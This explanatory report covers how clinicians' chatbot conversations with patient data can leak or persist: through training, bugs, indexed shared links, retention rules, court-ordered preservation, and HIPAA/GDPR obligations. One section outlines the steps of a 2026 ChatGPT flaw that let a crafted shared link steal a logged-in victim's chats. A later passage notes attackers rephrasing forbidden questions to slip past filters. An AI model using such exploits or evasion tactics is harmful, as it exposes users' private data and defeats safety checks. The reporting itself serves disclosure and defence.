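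Opting out keeps conversations from entering future training data. ChatGPT users can opt out under Data controls in the settings, and Claude has an equivalent privacy setting. If a Claude user turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using both old and new chats for future training. Deleting a chat also keeps it out of future training. Neither step removes a chat from a training run already in progress or from a finished model.

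An engineer can't find the woman's note in a trained model and delete it, because the model has no separate entry for it. Each piece of text slightly changes a great many weights, and all the other text changes those same weights. The certain way to remove the note is to train the model again from scratch without it, which no provider is likely to do for one user. A later model would also lack the note if it were trained from scratch on data that left it out, but might still contain it if it were made by training the old model further, judging by the 87% that survived in the medical experiments.

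If the clinician opts out the evening after pasting the note, the setting probably takes effect before the provider uses the conversation, but it may not if the clinician waits a year. Deletion can also come too late, because OpenAI exempts copies it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account.

### Faults that exposed one user's data to another

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories. CoinGape's *OpenAI'S Investigation Report On ChatGPT Bug* (2023) traces this to an error in an open-source library that ChatGPT used to connect to Redis, a system for storing data temporarily. The same error may have revealed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. That information included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards.

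This happened because the software around the model fetched stored data and gave it to the wrong customer. The model itself played no part. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* lists, among the fixes, an extra check that data from the temporary store belongs to the user who requested it. Chat apps commonly name conversations automatically, so a title alone can disclose a good deal. "Handover for patient with HIV" would be a natural title for the clinician's conversation.

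Two more flaws in ChatGPT became public in the autumn of 2026. In September, Ofonagoro (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session*, reported one that allowed an attacker to take over a user's session. The other came to light in October, and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), describes how it worked:

1. The attacker created a public chat containing a chart and a preview of web code, and sent the link to the victim.
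2. When the victim opened it while logged in, ChatGPT loaded a maths keyboard that accepted commands without checking them properly.
3. The attacker's code then ran as if the victim had started it, copied the victim's private messages and sent them to an outside server.

Security researchers at Parameter Labs reported the flaw on October 18, and OpenAI had fixed it by October 26. They tested the attack only on their own accounts, and InternetUA reports no theft from anyone else. Before the fix, a clinician who had never shared a conversation could have had the ward note stolen by opening someone else's link. The researchers advise opening links from unknown sources in a private browser tab without logging in.

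### Shared links that search engines found

The share button in a chatbot copies the conversation to a web page that anyone with the link can read. If the clinician shares the handover summary with a colleague this way, the page can also include the note pasted above it. Search engines find pages by following links from other pages, so if the colleague posts the link on a public forum, the page can show up in search results.

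Content from several companies' chatbots has become public. In June 2025, Meta AI users put text, audio and images on a public feed, seemingly by accident, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026). In July 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's results, almost 100,000 of them according to Nolan's *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the feature responsible, which it called an "experiment". Soon afterwards, hundreds of thousands of conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, appeared in search results in the same way. They included detailed questions about medical conditions, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline.

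Claude had a similar problem in 2025 and again in July 2026. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that at least 200 conversations from the second case were visible in Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo as well as Google. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *数百条Claude聊天记录被谷歌索引，Anthropic回应称用户主动分享所致* (2026), found that the exposed material included medical reports with patients' real names.

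Anthropic had tried to prevent this. Since September 2025, its site had used a robots.txt file to tell search engines not to fetch shared chats, but a search engine that obeys can still list a page's address if it finds a link to it elsewhere. To keep a page out of the results, a site has to mark it "noindex", which 凤凰网 reports Anthropic did on July 26, 2026. Southern (2026), in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, then found that robots.txt was still keeping Google from fetching the pages, so Google could not read the mark.

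The conversations disappeared from Google's results within days, but many of the links still worked, and people had already saved and circulated copies. Anthropic responded that nobody can guess the links, and that search engines find them only after someone posts them publicly. That is accurate, but the share window told users that "anyone with the link" could read the chat and did not clearly warn them about search engines.

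Users can withdraw their shared links in the settings, under Shared chats in Claude's privacy section and in the list of shared links under ChatGPT's data controls. Withdrawing a link does not delete copies that others have made. If the colleague needs only the handover summary, the clinician can avoid creating a public page by copying that text into the hospital's own messaging system.

### How well each route is documented

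The evidence is by far the strongest for exposure through sharing, which has revealed hundreds of thousands of conversations at several companies. Reporters have read medical details in them. The next strongest evidence is for faults in the service. A fault in March 2023 affected real users, but the only conversation data it is known to have exposed were titles. The flaw of October 2026 exposed whole conversations only in tests.

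Experiments on medical records show that a model can learn a patient's diagnosis during training and reveal it to someone who knows a few facts about the patient. However, these experiments used identifiable records and repeated training, and there is no known case of a model revealing a detail it learned this way from an ordinary chat.

The order partly reflects what outsiders can observe. Anyone can find a shared chat with a search engine, while a leak through training might look like a lucky guess, and only the provider could check whether the detail was in the training data. So the lack of known cases is less reassuring than it appears. For a clinician with a personal account, opting out before pasting anything is free and keeps later conversations out of training, but it doesn't protect a chat shared with a colleague by link.

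## How long do providers keep ordinary users' conversations, and who can read them?

OpenAI keeps a saved ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, while Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Once a user deletes a chat, OpenAI and Anthropic generally take up to 30 days to erase it. Companies can keep copies for years if a person has reviewed the chat, safety software has flagged it or the user has rated it, and a court can order a company to keep chats it would otherwise erase. People read some of these copies, including outside contractors and, in lawsuits, the other side's lawyers.

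### Why companies store conversations

Providers keep chats partly because users expect to be able to return to them. In its rules for Gemini, Google says it also uses chats to find fraud, abuse and security problems, improve its models, deal with feedback, and answer lawful requests from authorities. It keeps even temporary chats for 72 hours, partly so that Gemini can use the last 24 hours of a chat as context and partly in case a system fails.

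A stored record can affect an answer only if a feature searches it, and OpenAI describes much of what it stores as hard to search. In a December court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses records of conversations before moving them offline, after which only a few details, such as the chat's date, remain searchable. To find every chat that mentions *The New York Times*, OpenAI would first have to decompress billions of conversations.

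Newer records are easier to search. OpenAI keeps them in searchable "30-day tables" before deleting or compressing them, according to a July court filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing the company. The publishers also dispute how hard the older records are to search.

### The rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The table covers personal accounts as of December 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* (updated in early November), Anthropic's undated consumer retention rules, and Google's rules of October 26. "Not stated" means these sources give no figure. The entry on human review at OpenAI comes from news reports.

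| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | As long as "reasonably necessary", or until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days, except de-identified copies and those needed for security or law | Up to 30 days, except those needed for law, disputes or action against misuse | Time to erase not stated; reviewed copies stay up to 3 years |
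| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Not stated; never used for training | 72 hours |
| Chats used for training | Not stated | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Not stated separately; reviewed chats up to 3 years |
| Flagged chats | Not stated | Up to 2 years, and their safety scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years if a person reviews them |
| Feedback | Not stated | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
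| Human review | Contractors read some chats | Not stated | Trained reviewers, including contractors, read some chats |

Anthropic's retention periods are the longest in the table, partly because it publishes them. OpenAI's exception for "security or legal obligations" has no upper limit, so a flagged ChatGPT conversation could be kept for less than two years or for much longer.

### One deleted conversation under each set of rules

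Suppose the clinician pastes the woman's note into a personal account on December 1, 2026, and deletes the chat on December 5.

In ChatGPT, the deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI's support staff can't restore it. OpenAI schedules its own copy for permanent deletion within 30 days, or by January 4, 2027. The News Plaintiffs quote an OpenAI lawyer as telling the court in May 2026 that the company holds material marked for deletion for 30 days "so that we can go back". Deletion doesn't remove a copy that OpenAI has already de-identified and unlinked from the account. An uploaded copy of the note may also remain in the Library.

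In Claude, the chat also leaves the history immediately and Anthropic's storage by January 4, but three things can keep some of it for longer:

- If the clinician has allowed training, Anthropic may hold a de-identified copy for up to five years. Deleted chats stay out of future training, so the copy should at least go unused, but the rules leave it unclear whether Anthropic then erases it.
- If safety software flags the chat as a breach of Anthropic's usage policy, the text can stay until December 2028 and the scores that the software gave it until December 2033. A note about pneumonia is unlikely to trigger this. A question about a fatal dose might.
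- If the clinician gave the handover summary a thumbs up, Anthropic keeps the data that goes with the rating until December 2031, apparently whether or not the chat still exists.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. A clinician who taps a button to rate a summary as good has probably not considered that this affects how long the provider stores a patient's diagnosis.

Google would have kept the Gemini chat until June 2028 if the clinician had done nothing. Deleting it on December 5 removes it from the clinician's activity record. But if Google had already picked it for human review, it can keep the reviewed copy for up to three years, perhaps until December 2029.

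That copy survives because Google, as a privacy measure, disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside reviewer. When the user later deletes the chat, nothing links the reviewer's copy to it. The measure protects the clinician by hiding which account the chat came from, but it leaves the woman's name and diagnosis in the text of the note.

If a clinician had turned off the Keep Activity setting beforehand, Google would have kept the chat for only 72 hours, until December 4. But if a user with the setting off rates an answer or reports a problem, Google also collects context that may include the last 24 hours of the user's chats and any files in them. A report about a recipe in the evening could therefore include the ward note from that morning. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

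### The people who read chats

Google says human reviewers read some Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Other reviewers check chats for safety and for breaches of Google's terms. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Users can keep future conversations from the reviewers who help improve the service by turning off Keep Activity or using a temporary chat, but safety reviewers may still read them.

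OpenAI's use of human reviewers drew wide attention in September 2026. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked internal documents and real prompts to report that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models, and that some of the chats contained sensitive personal information. The readers reportedly include hundreds of contractors (Constantin, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI anonymises the chats first but acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain visible (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*, 2026). The reviews were still going on in November (WKNO, *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions*, 2026).

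Two users responded with a proposed class action. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The main issue is consent and notice, since few people would object to a company checking its product on chats that users had knowingly offered. In Europe, Constantin notes, a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court makes the company that collects the data responsible for telling users. OpenAI's current retention page doesn't mention human readers.

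The chance that any one conversation is reviewed is probably small. If reviewers had read five million of ten billion chats (invented but plausible numbers), it would be one in 2,000. The chance might be higher for a ward note, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it selects chats, and a company that wants better medical answers has a reason to choose medical conversations.

Anthropic's retention rules don't mention human readers either, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because bug reports are of little use unless someone reads them.

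### The 2025 order to stop deleting

A court can suspend a company's deletion rules, as one did in 2025 for a large share of ChatGPT's users. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, for copying its articles to train AI models, and other publishers later joined. The publishers also argue that ChatGPT sometimes repeats their articles to users. The evidence for that is in users' conversations, which OpenAI was deleting when users asked.

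In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep this material. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. Output logs are stored records of prompts and ChatGPT's replies.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered users on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a zero data retention agreement, but not Enterprise or Edu customers. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order also covered temporary chats.

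If a clinician with a Plus account deleted a note on June 1, 2025, OpenAI's own rules called for erasing it by July 1. Under the court order, OpenAI instead had to move the note to a separate store and keep it for as long as the court required.

OpenAI objected that the demand was far too broad and rested on speculation that the publishers might find something useful. It also argued that keeping deleted chats indefinitely broke its promises to users and industry norms. The publishers answered that a company has to stop routine deletions once someone sues it, and that OpenAI should have done so at the end of 2023. They said it had since destroyed billions of consumer chats that might have contained their articles.

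Both arguments concern the same chats. Many of the records that the publishers describe as destroyed evidence are chats that users had deleted or had held with chat history turned off. Those users had no part in the lawsuit, and OpenAI had told them it would erase their chats.

### What became of the preserved chats

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, and it went back to its usual deletion rules. In an October update, however, OpenAI wrote that it would continue to store a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because the *Times* still demanded it. The set includes data from before the order, presumably because chats that users deleted in late April were still within the 30-day deletion window when the order arrived.

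OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can open this data, and only to meet legal obligations. At the time of the update, OpenAI was not giving it to the *Times* or the court. The company also no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The ward note that the clinician deleted in June 2025 should therefore be gone if she works in London, though a copy may well have remained after the order ended if she works in Chicago.

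The publishers give a very different account of the same months. In their July 2026 filing, they allege that OpenAI considered how to comply with the order, decided that it would be difficult, and kept deleting. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the roughly 20 million chats the publishers had selected as a sample, about 5%, because the originals no longer existed. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Wang said that how and whether OpenAI had complied was a continuing issue.

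These are the publishers' allegations, and the published filing redacts much of the testimony behind them. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the *Times* of invading the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case. The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to instruct the jury that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying of their work.

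### Twenty million chats for the other side

In May 2025, the publishers suing OpenAI first proposed that it give their lawyers a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's figure. The sample came from chats held between December 2022 and November 2024 and excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

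The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had agreed to produce. The publishers expected all of it, but in October 2025 OpenAI offered to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes this as a change of position. OpenAI denies that it ever promised more.

OpenAI's strongest argument was that the publishers' lawyers would receive millions of chats about other people's money, marriages and health in order to get a small number of relevant ones. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations had some particular bearing on their claims, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

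OpenAI also argued that de-identification doesn't make a chat harmless. It removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but leaves the private matters users discuss. The company added that the court had protected the *Times*' own chats with OpenAI's models from disclosure, and asked why people outside the case should get less protection than the newspaper that brought it.

In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. She accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but thought de-identification addressed them. She also considered the whole sample relevant. Chats that reproduce articles bear on the publishers' claims, and the others bear on OpenAI's defence because they show what else people use ChatGPT for, which matters to any argument that copying is rare.

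On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision, as National Law Review (2026) reported. OpenAI had relied on an earlier wiretap case, but Stein found the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business.

That reasoning fits a person who types in their own secrets better than it fits a patient. The clinician gave OpenAI the information about the woman on the ward, who may not know it was shared. Neither of them would have had a chance to object, since the users whose chats were in the sample were not parties to the case.

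OpenAI first delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on January 22. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says it protected its users by de-identifying the chats and setting up access controls to stop the *Times* from copying or printing anything that isn't directly relevant. The publishers regard the redactions as another way of hiding evidence, and point out that OpenAI redacted even the names of the publishers' own websites.

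In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by music publishers, a California court also required Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records of prompts and answers. When Judge Wang cited *Concord* against OpenAI, the company replied that the case proved little, because Anthropic had offered the full sample voluntarily and the California court had never weighed users' privacy.

### Another 88 million

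On March 9, 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, reported that the "recently discovered" chats were anonymous and that the two sides still had to settle the privacy safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the chats date from before OpenAI introduced a filter that stops ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, so they are a good place to look for copying.

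The News Plaintiffs describe two collections of chats, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. OpenAI had compiled the larger one by June 2023 for Project Giraffe, an internal test of how often its models repeat text from their training data. OpenAI resisted handing over the chats, arguing that they were unrepresentative, irrelevant and private.

For users, the age of the larger collection may matter more than its size, because OpenAI's exception for de-identified copies could let a chat remain there long after the user deletes it. Suppose a clinician typed a note into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 and deleted the chat a year later. If OpenAI had copied that chat into the collection and removed its link to the account, the copy would presumably have survived the deletion and could have gone to the publishers in 2026.

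*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the copyright case was still unresolved in early November 2026. The publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment.

No known order covers a note that a clinician types into ChatGPT in December 2026. The general duty to keep chats has ended, and the sample of 20 million chats stops in November 2024. A new lawsuit could lead to a new order, and users might learn of it only afterwards, as many did in 2025. Deleting a chat early gives some protection, because an order can preserve only what still exists. The May 2025 order, for example, could not preserve chats that OpenAI had fully erased by April.

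## When may a clinician or hospital give patient data to a chatbot?

In the United States, a hospital may put identifiable patient data into a chatbot once the chatbot's provider has signed a contract to protect that data, and only through the features the contract covers. Hospitals in the EU and the UK also need a contract, plus a legal ground for using health data and a reason for how long they keep it. A clinician's personal account normally meets neither set of requirements, whatever its privacy settings.

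### How often clinicians type in patient data

Most physicians now use AI at work. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of US physicians reported at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports that 92% of 1,165 physicians surveyed in seven countries in March 2026 used generative AI in clinical practice, and 83% used ChatGPT. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* reports that the share of US physicians who use AI several times a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026.

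OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, may be growing fastest. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*.

None of these figures measures how often clinicians enter patient data, because a physician can ask a chatbot whether an antibiotic is safe in pregnancy without describing anyone. The American Medical Association's list of tasks gives a slightly better indication, since 28% of physicians used AI to summarise charts, which requires patient details. But many of them presumably used software that their hospital had approved. More physicians worried about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution (71%) than with tools their institution provides (42%).

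*Physician Use of Large Language Models* (2025) examined what physicians typed, using 106,942 queries that 989 users, mostly in China, sent to ChatGPT models through another company's website between August 2023 and April 2024. Software found personal identifiers in 2.68% of the queries. The researchers call the risk low, but that is an average of about three such queries per user in under eight months.

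The count includes identifiers of people other than patients, so the rate for patients is probably lower. Of the 958 queries containing a name, 576 involved writing and editing, where the name could belong to a co-author. Only 13 queries contained a medical number. But the software looked for identifiers, so it could miss a diagnosis with no name attached. The users had also agreed to the data collection, which may have made them more careful. Only 12% of their queries concerned clinical practice. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for hospitals in the US or Europe.

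Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming, restricted the AI tool OpenEvidence after finding that a physician had used it with information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). In Europe, an investigation by the researcher Júlia Keserű and the rights group Liberties drew on more than 50 interviews with hospital staff, academics and patient advocates. It found that doctors under pressure were entering patient data into ChatGPT and Gemini without de-identifying it or getting their hospital's formal approval, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂* (2026). Such interviews can show that a practice exists in many places, but not how common it is.

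### What HIPAA requires

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to particular organisations and the companies that work for them, not to health information wherever it goes. The organisations it binds directly, called covered entities, are health insurers, the clearing houses that process claims, and nearly all hospitals and clinicians. Protected health information (PHI) is health information they hold that identifies a patient or could reasonably do so, such as a ward note.

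An outside company that handles protected health information (PHI) for a hospital is a business associate, and HIPAA requires the two to sign a business associate agreement (BAA) before the company receives any PHI. Under the November 2024 version of OpenAI's BAA, OpenAI may use PHI only as the contract and the law allow. It must safeguard the data, report breaches, hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions and, when the contract ends, certify on request that it has returned or destroyed the data. If the hospital buys its chatbot from a software company that uses OpenAI's model, the hospital signs an agreement with the software company, which is its business associate, and the software company signs one with OpenAI, which is its subcontractor.

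The same note therefore has a different legal status depending on where the clinician pastes it:

| | Personal ChatGPT account | ChatGPT for Healthcare with a signed BAA |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed the terms with OpenAI | The clinician, as a private customer | The hospital |
| What OpenAI owes the hospital under HIPAA | Nothing | Safeguards, limits on use, reports of breaches |
| Use for training | Possible, depending on settings | Not by default |
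| Does OpenAI store the conversation? | Yes | It may |
| May the clinician paste the note? | Not without the woman's written authorisation | Yes, for a proper purpose and with covered features |

Limiting what the chatbot stores makes little difference to whether the disclosure is allowed. If a clinician enters patient data through a personal account, the hospital has disclosed PHI to a company that never agreed to protect it, even if the clinician turns off training, uses a temporary chat and deletes it an hour later. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) treats the provider as a potential adversary when there is no BAA, because the provider has the entire conversation and no contractual duty under HIPAA to safeguard it.

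OpenAI also offers a BAA with ChatGPT for Clinicians. That should suit a doctor who runs a solo practice and is the covered entity. A clinician employed by a hospital would normally need the hospital to approve the arrangement, because the hospital is responsible for the records.

Even with a signed BAA, a hospital must generally limit what it discloses to what the purpose requires, under HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. In OpenAI's 2024 agreement, both sides acknowledge in advance that whatever the hospital sends is the minimum necessary, so the person pasting the data must judge what is needed. For the letter to the daughter, the clinician could have left out the HIV diagnosis, the blood results and most of the medicines.

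The agreement also makes the hospital solely responsible for matching each answer to the right patient. If the chatbot puts the woman's HIV into the letter about the second pneumonia patient, OpenAI can argue that the contract makes the hospital responsible. HIPAA lets patients ask for restrictions on how their data is used, and the hospital must also make sure it hasn't agreed to any that would affect OpenAI's use of the data. If the hospital had agreed to share the woman's HIV status only with her treating team, pasting the note could break that promise even in a covered workspace.

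Two hospitals can reach opposite decisions about the same product because so much depends on the contract and set-up. Monument Health restricted OpenEvidence. *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the Los Angeles hospital built the tool into its electronic records in May 2026. There, the tool can use a patient's medicines, allergies and past procedures. HIT Consultant reports that OpenEvidence uses that information only for the active session and doesn't store it.

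### The rules in Europe and the UK

The GDPR puts health data in a special category of personal data that organisations may not use unless an exception applies. Hospitals usually rely on the exception for diagnosis and care by people bound by professional secrecy. That exception covers a handover summary, so the woman on a ward in Berlin would not normally have to consent to one. The UK kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU.

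Under the GDPR, the hospital is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A company that handles the data only on the hospital's instructions is a processor, and the two must have a written contract. The contract must hold the company to documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, govern its use of subcontractors and make it delete or return the data when the service ends. If a clinician uses a personal account, the hospital has given the provider no instructions, and the provider may use the chat for its own purposes, such as improving its models, so it would be hard to describe the provider as the hospital's processor.

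The GDPR also limits how long data can be stored, while HIPAA has no general equivalent. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, but the hospital may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, and it must be able to justify that period. Keeping data for thirty days to detect misuse may be easy to justify, but it would be harder to justify keeping a copy of a conversation for two years because safety software flagged it by mistake.

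Before using health data on a large scale, a hospital must by law assess the risks in writing, in a data protection impact assessment. In its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes, NHS England tells health organisations to complete one. A chatbot that summarises ward notes raises much the same questions about contracts, storage and access as a scribe does.

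Even with a sound data contract, staff may not be allowed to use the tool for clinical work. Petersson and Holmén (2026) explain in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* that the EU's medical device rules require a conformity assessment for AI tools with a clinical purpose, and that general tools such as ChatGPT have not had one. Asking whether a dose is wrong for a patient's kidneys looks like a clinical purpose, while asking for a politer version of a letter probably isn't.

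In the winter of 2023–24, Petersson and Holmén surveyed 357 Swedish physicians who already used AI. Some used unauthorised tools as a second opinion on rare cases, and others used them for documentation and messages to patients. The researchers conclude that hospitals cannot rely on bans alone, because the tools fill gaps in what hospitals provide. Keserű blames the rules, which hospital managers describe as cumbersome and often contradictory. European companies that make health tools also struggle to get through the approval process. But she warns that simplifying the rules could weaken patients' rights.

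The argument about gaps is a persuasive explanation of why clinicians do this, but it doesn't make the disclosure lawful. It also suggests that a hospital that blocks one tool should offer another the same day. At Monument Health, the chief information officer faced objections after restricting OpenEvidence.

### Which ChatGPT features a hospital agreement covers

A BAA with OpenAI covers specific products and specific features within them. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, updated in November 2026, lists ordinary chats, projects, voice, files in the Library and web search as covered. ChatGPT searches the web in these workspaces using OpenAI's own index and does not send queries to outside search companies such as Bing. This matters because a question about a rare illness could itself identify a patient.

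The same list excludes improved memory, ChatGPT's running summary of the user. This feature is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter PHI when using it. In January, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026) included "Memory" without qualification. The November list still covers "shared memory". A hospital that wrote its staff guidance in January could therefore be wrongly telling clinicians that any memory feature is safe for patient data.

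An administrator might turn on improved memory for the ward, perhaps to save clinicians from repeating how they like their summaries. When the clinician pastes the note into an ordinary chat, that chat is a covered feature, but improved memory can use past chats. The safest reading of OpenAI's rule is that anyone with improved memory on should keep PHI out of every chat. On that reading, turning on the setting could take the ward's normal work outside the agreement.

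The agreement also excludes scheduled tasks triggered by events in a connected app, and the browser that ChatGPT's Work mode can operate in the cloud. It covers the use of plugins, but OpenAI cautions that it may not cover a connected outside service. New features may not be on either list, and OpenAI doesn't treat them as covered until it adds them to the covered list.

The BAA's coverage of a feature also doesn't mean that clinicians should use it with patient data. The covered features include publishing websites to the public internet. The BAA obliges OpenAI to protect the PHI it processes for such a site, but a clinician who published a page with the woman's name on it would still have disclosed her diagnosis publicly.

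### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic offers organisations that use its API three arrangements for handling data. Zero data retention (ZDR) means Anthropic does not store prompts and answers after replying. HIPAA readiness allows storage but adds safeguards such as encryption, access controls and audit logs. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is a newer form of ZDR in which certain safety data goes into the customer's own storage. Anthropic now calls the original form "legacy" ZDR.

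| | Legacy ZDR | HIPAA readiness | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic store prompts and answers? | No | It may, with safeguards | No |
| Does the arrangement include a BAA? | No, the hospital has to sign one separately | Yes, signing one is part of the set-up | Not among the routes Anthropic lists for using its most capable models under a BAA |
| Are the most capable models available? | Only if Anthropic authorises it | Yes, with 30 days of storage | Yes, for eligible organisations |
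| If the user's request includes an uncovered feature | It usually goes through | The API usually rejects it | It usually goes through |

Anthropic recommends HIPAA readiness to organisations that handle protected health information (PHI) and tells them they don't also need zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR is the strictest storage rule, but it doesn't necessarily give a hospital the best legal protection. It reduces the number of copies, which also leaves less for a court to order preserved. Under HIPAA readiness, a business associate agreement (BAA) makes the company answerable for what it does with the data.

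According to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, a hospital's signed BAA covers its use of the ordinary API with ZDR, but not with standard storage. The BAA also covers the HIPAA-ready API, which uses standard storage. So whether the agreement covers a clinician's note can depend on how the hospital's account is configured, even when the model and Anthropic's storage rules are the same.

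Coverage also varies by feature. Anthropic's web fetch tool, which retrieves web pages, can qualify for ZDR but not for HIPAA coverage. The same is true of threshold compaction, which automatically summarises long conversations, so a hospital chatbot on the HIPAA-ready API would need another way to shorten conversations that outgrow its context window. HIPAA coverage includes a PDF chart sent inside a message, but not one uploaded through the separate Files API.

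Under HIPAA readiness, the API blocks most features that the BAA doesn't cover and returns an error. A ZDR account has no such check, so a hospital's programmers can't conclude from a successful request that the BAA covers the features they used. Even under HIPAA readiness, the API doesn't block a few uncovered tools that run on the customer's own machines.

For staff to use the Claude app with patient data, the hospital needs an Enterprise plan, and its account owner has to switch on HIPAA compliance and accept the BAA. Anthropic says the agreement then covers chat, projects, voice and web search. The hospital can still turn on connectors to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, but the agreement doesn't cover data that goes to other companies through them. Anthropic's table of Enterprise chat features has no entry for memory, so a hospital that wants to use memory with patient data would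 have to check Anthropic's implementation guide first.

### Why the most capable models come with 30 days of storage

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required that conversations with its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, be stored for 30 days. These models include Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors up to version 5.2. The name "Covered" is unrelated to coverage under a business associate agreement. The rule mainly affects organisations that had zero data retention, since Anthropic already stored the conversations of most other customers.

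Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives as the reason that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each version can look like an oddity on its own. The company says its software can detect larger campaigns, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, only by comparing many requests.

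By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If automated systems flag one for potential harm, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the conversations that were not flagged, unless the law requires it to keep them.

Suppose the hospital uses Claude Fable 5.2 through the HIPAA-ready API and the clinician sends the note on December 1, 2026. Anthropic would normally delete it by the end of the month. If its software flagged the conversation, Anthropic could keep the prompts and answers for up to two years, until December 2028. This exception applies under any arrangement, so even a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) can't assume that no copy exists. These models have extra safeguards for biology, so a detailed question about a dangerous infection might trigger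 a flag.

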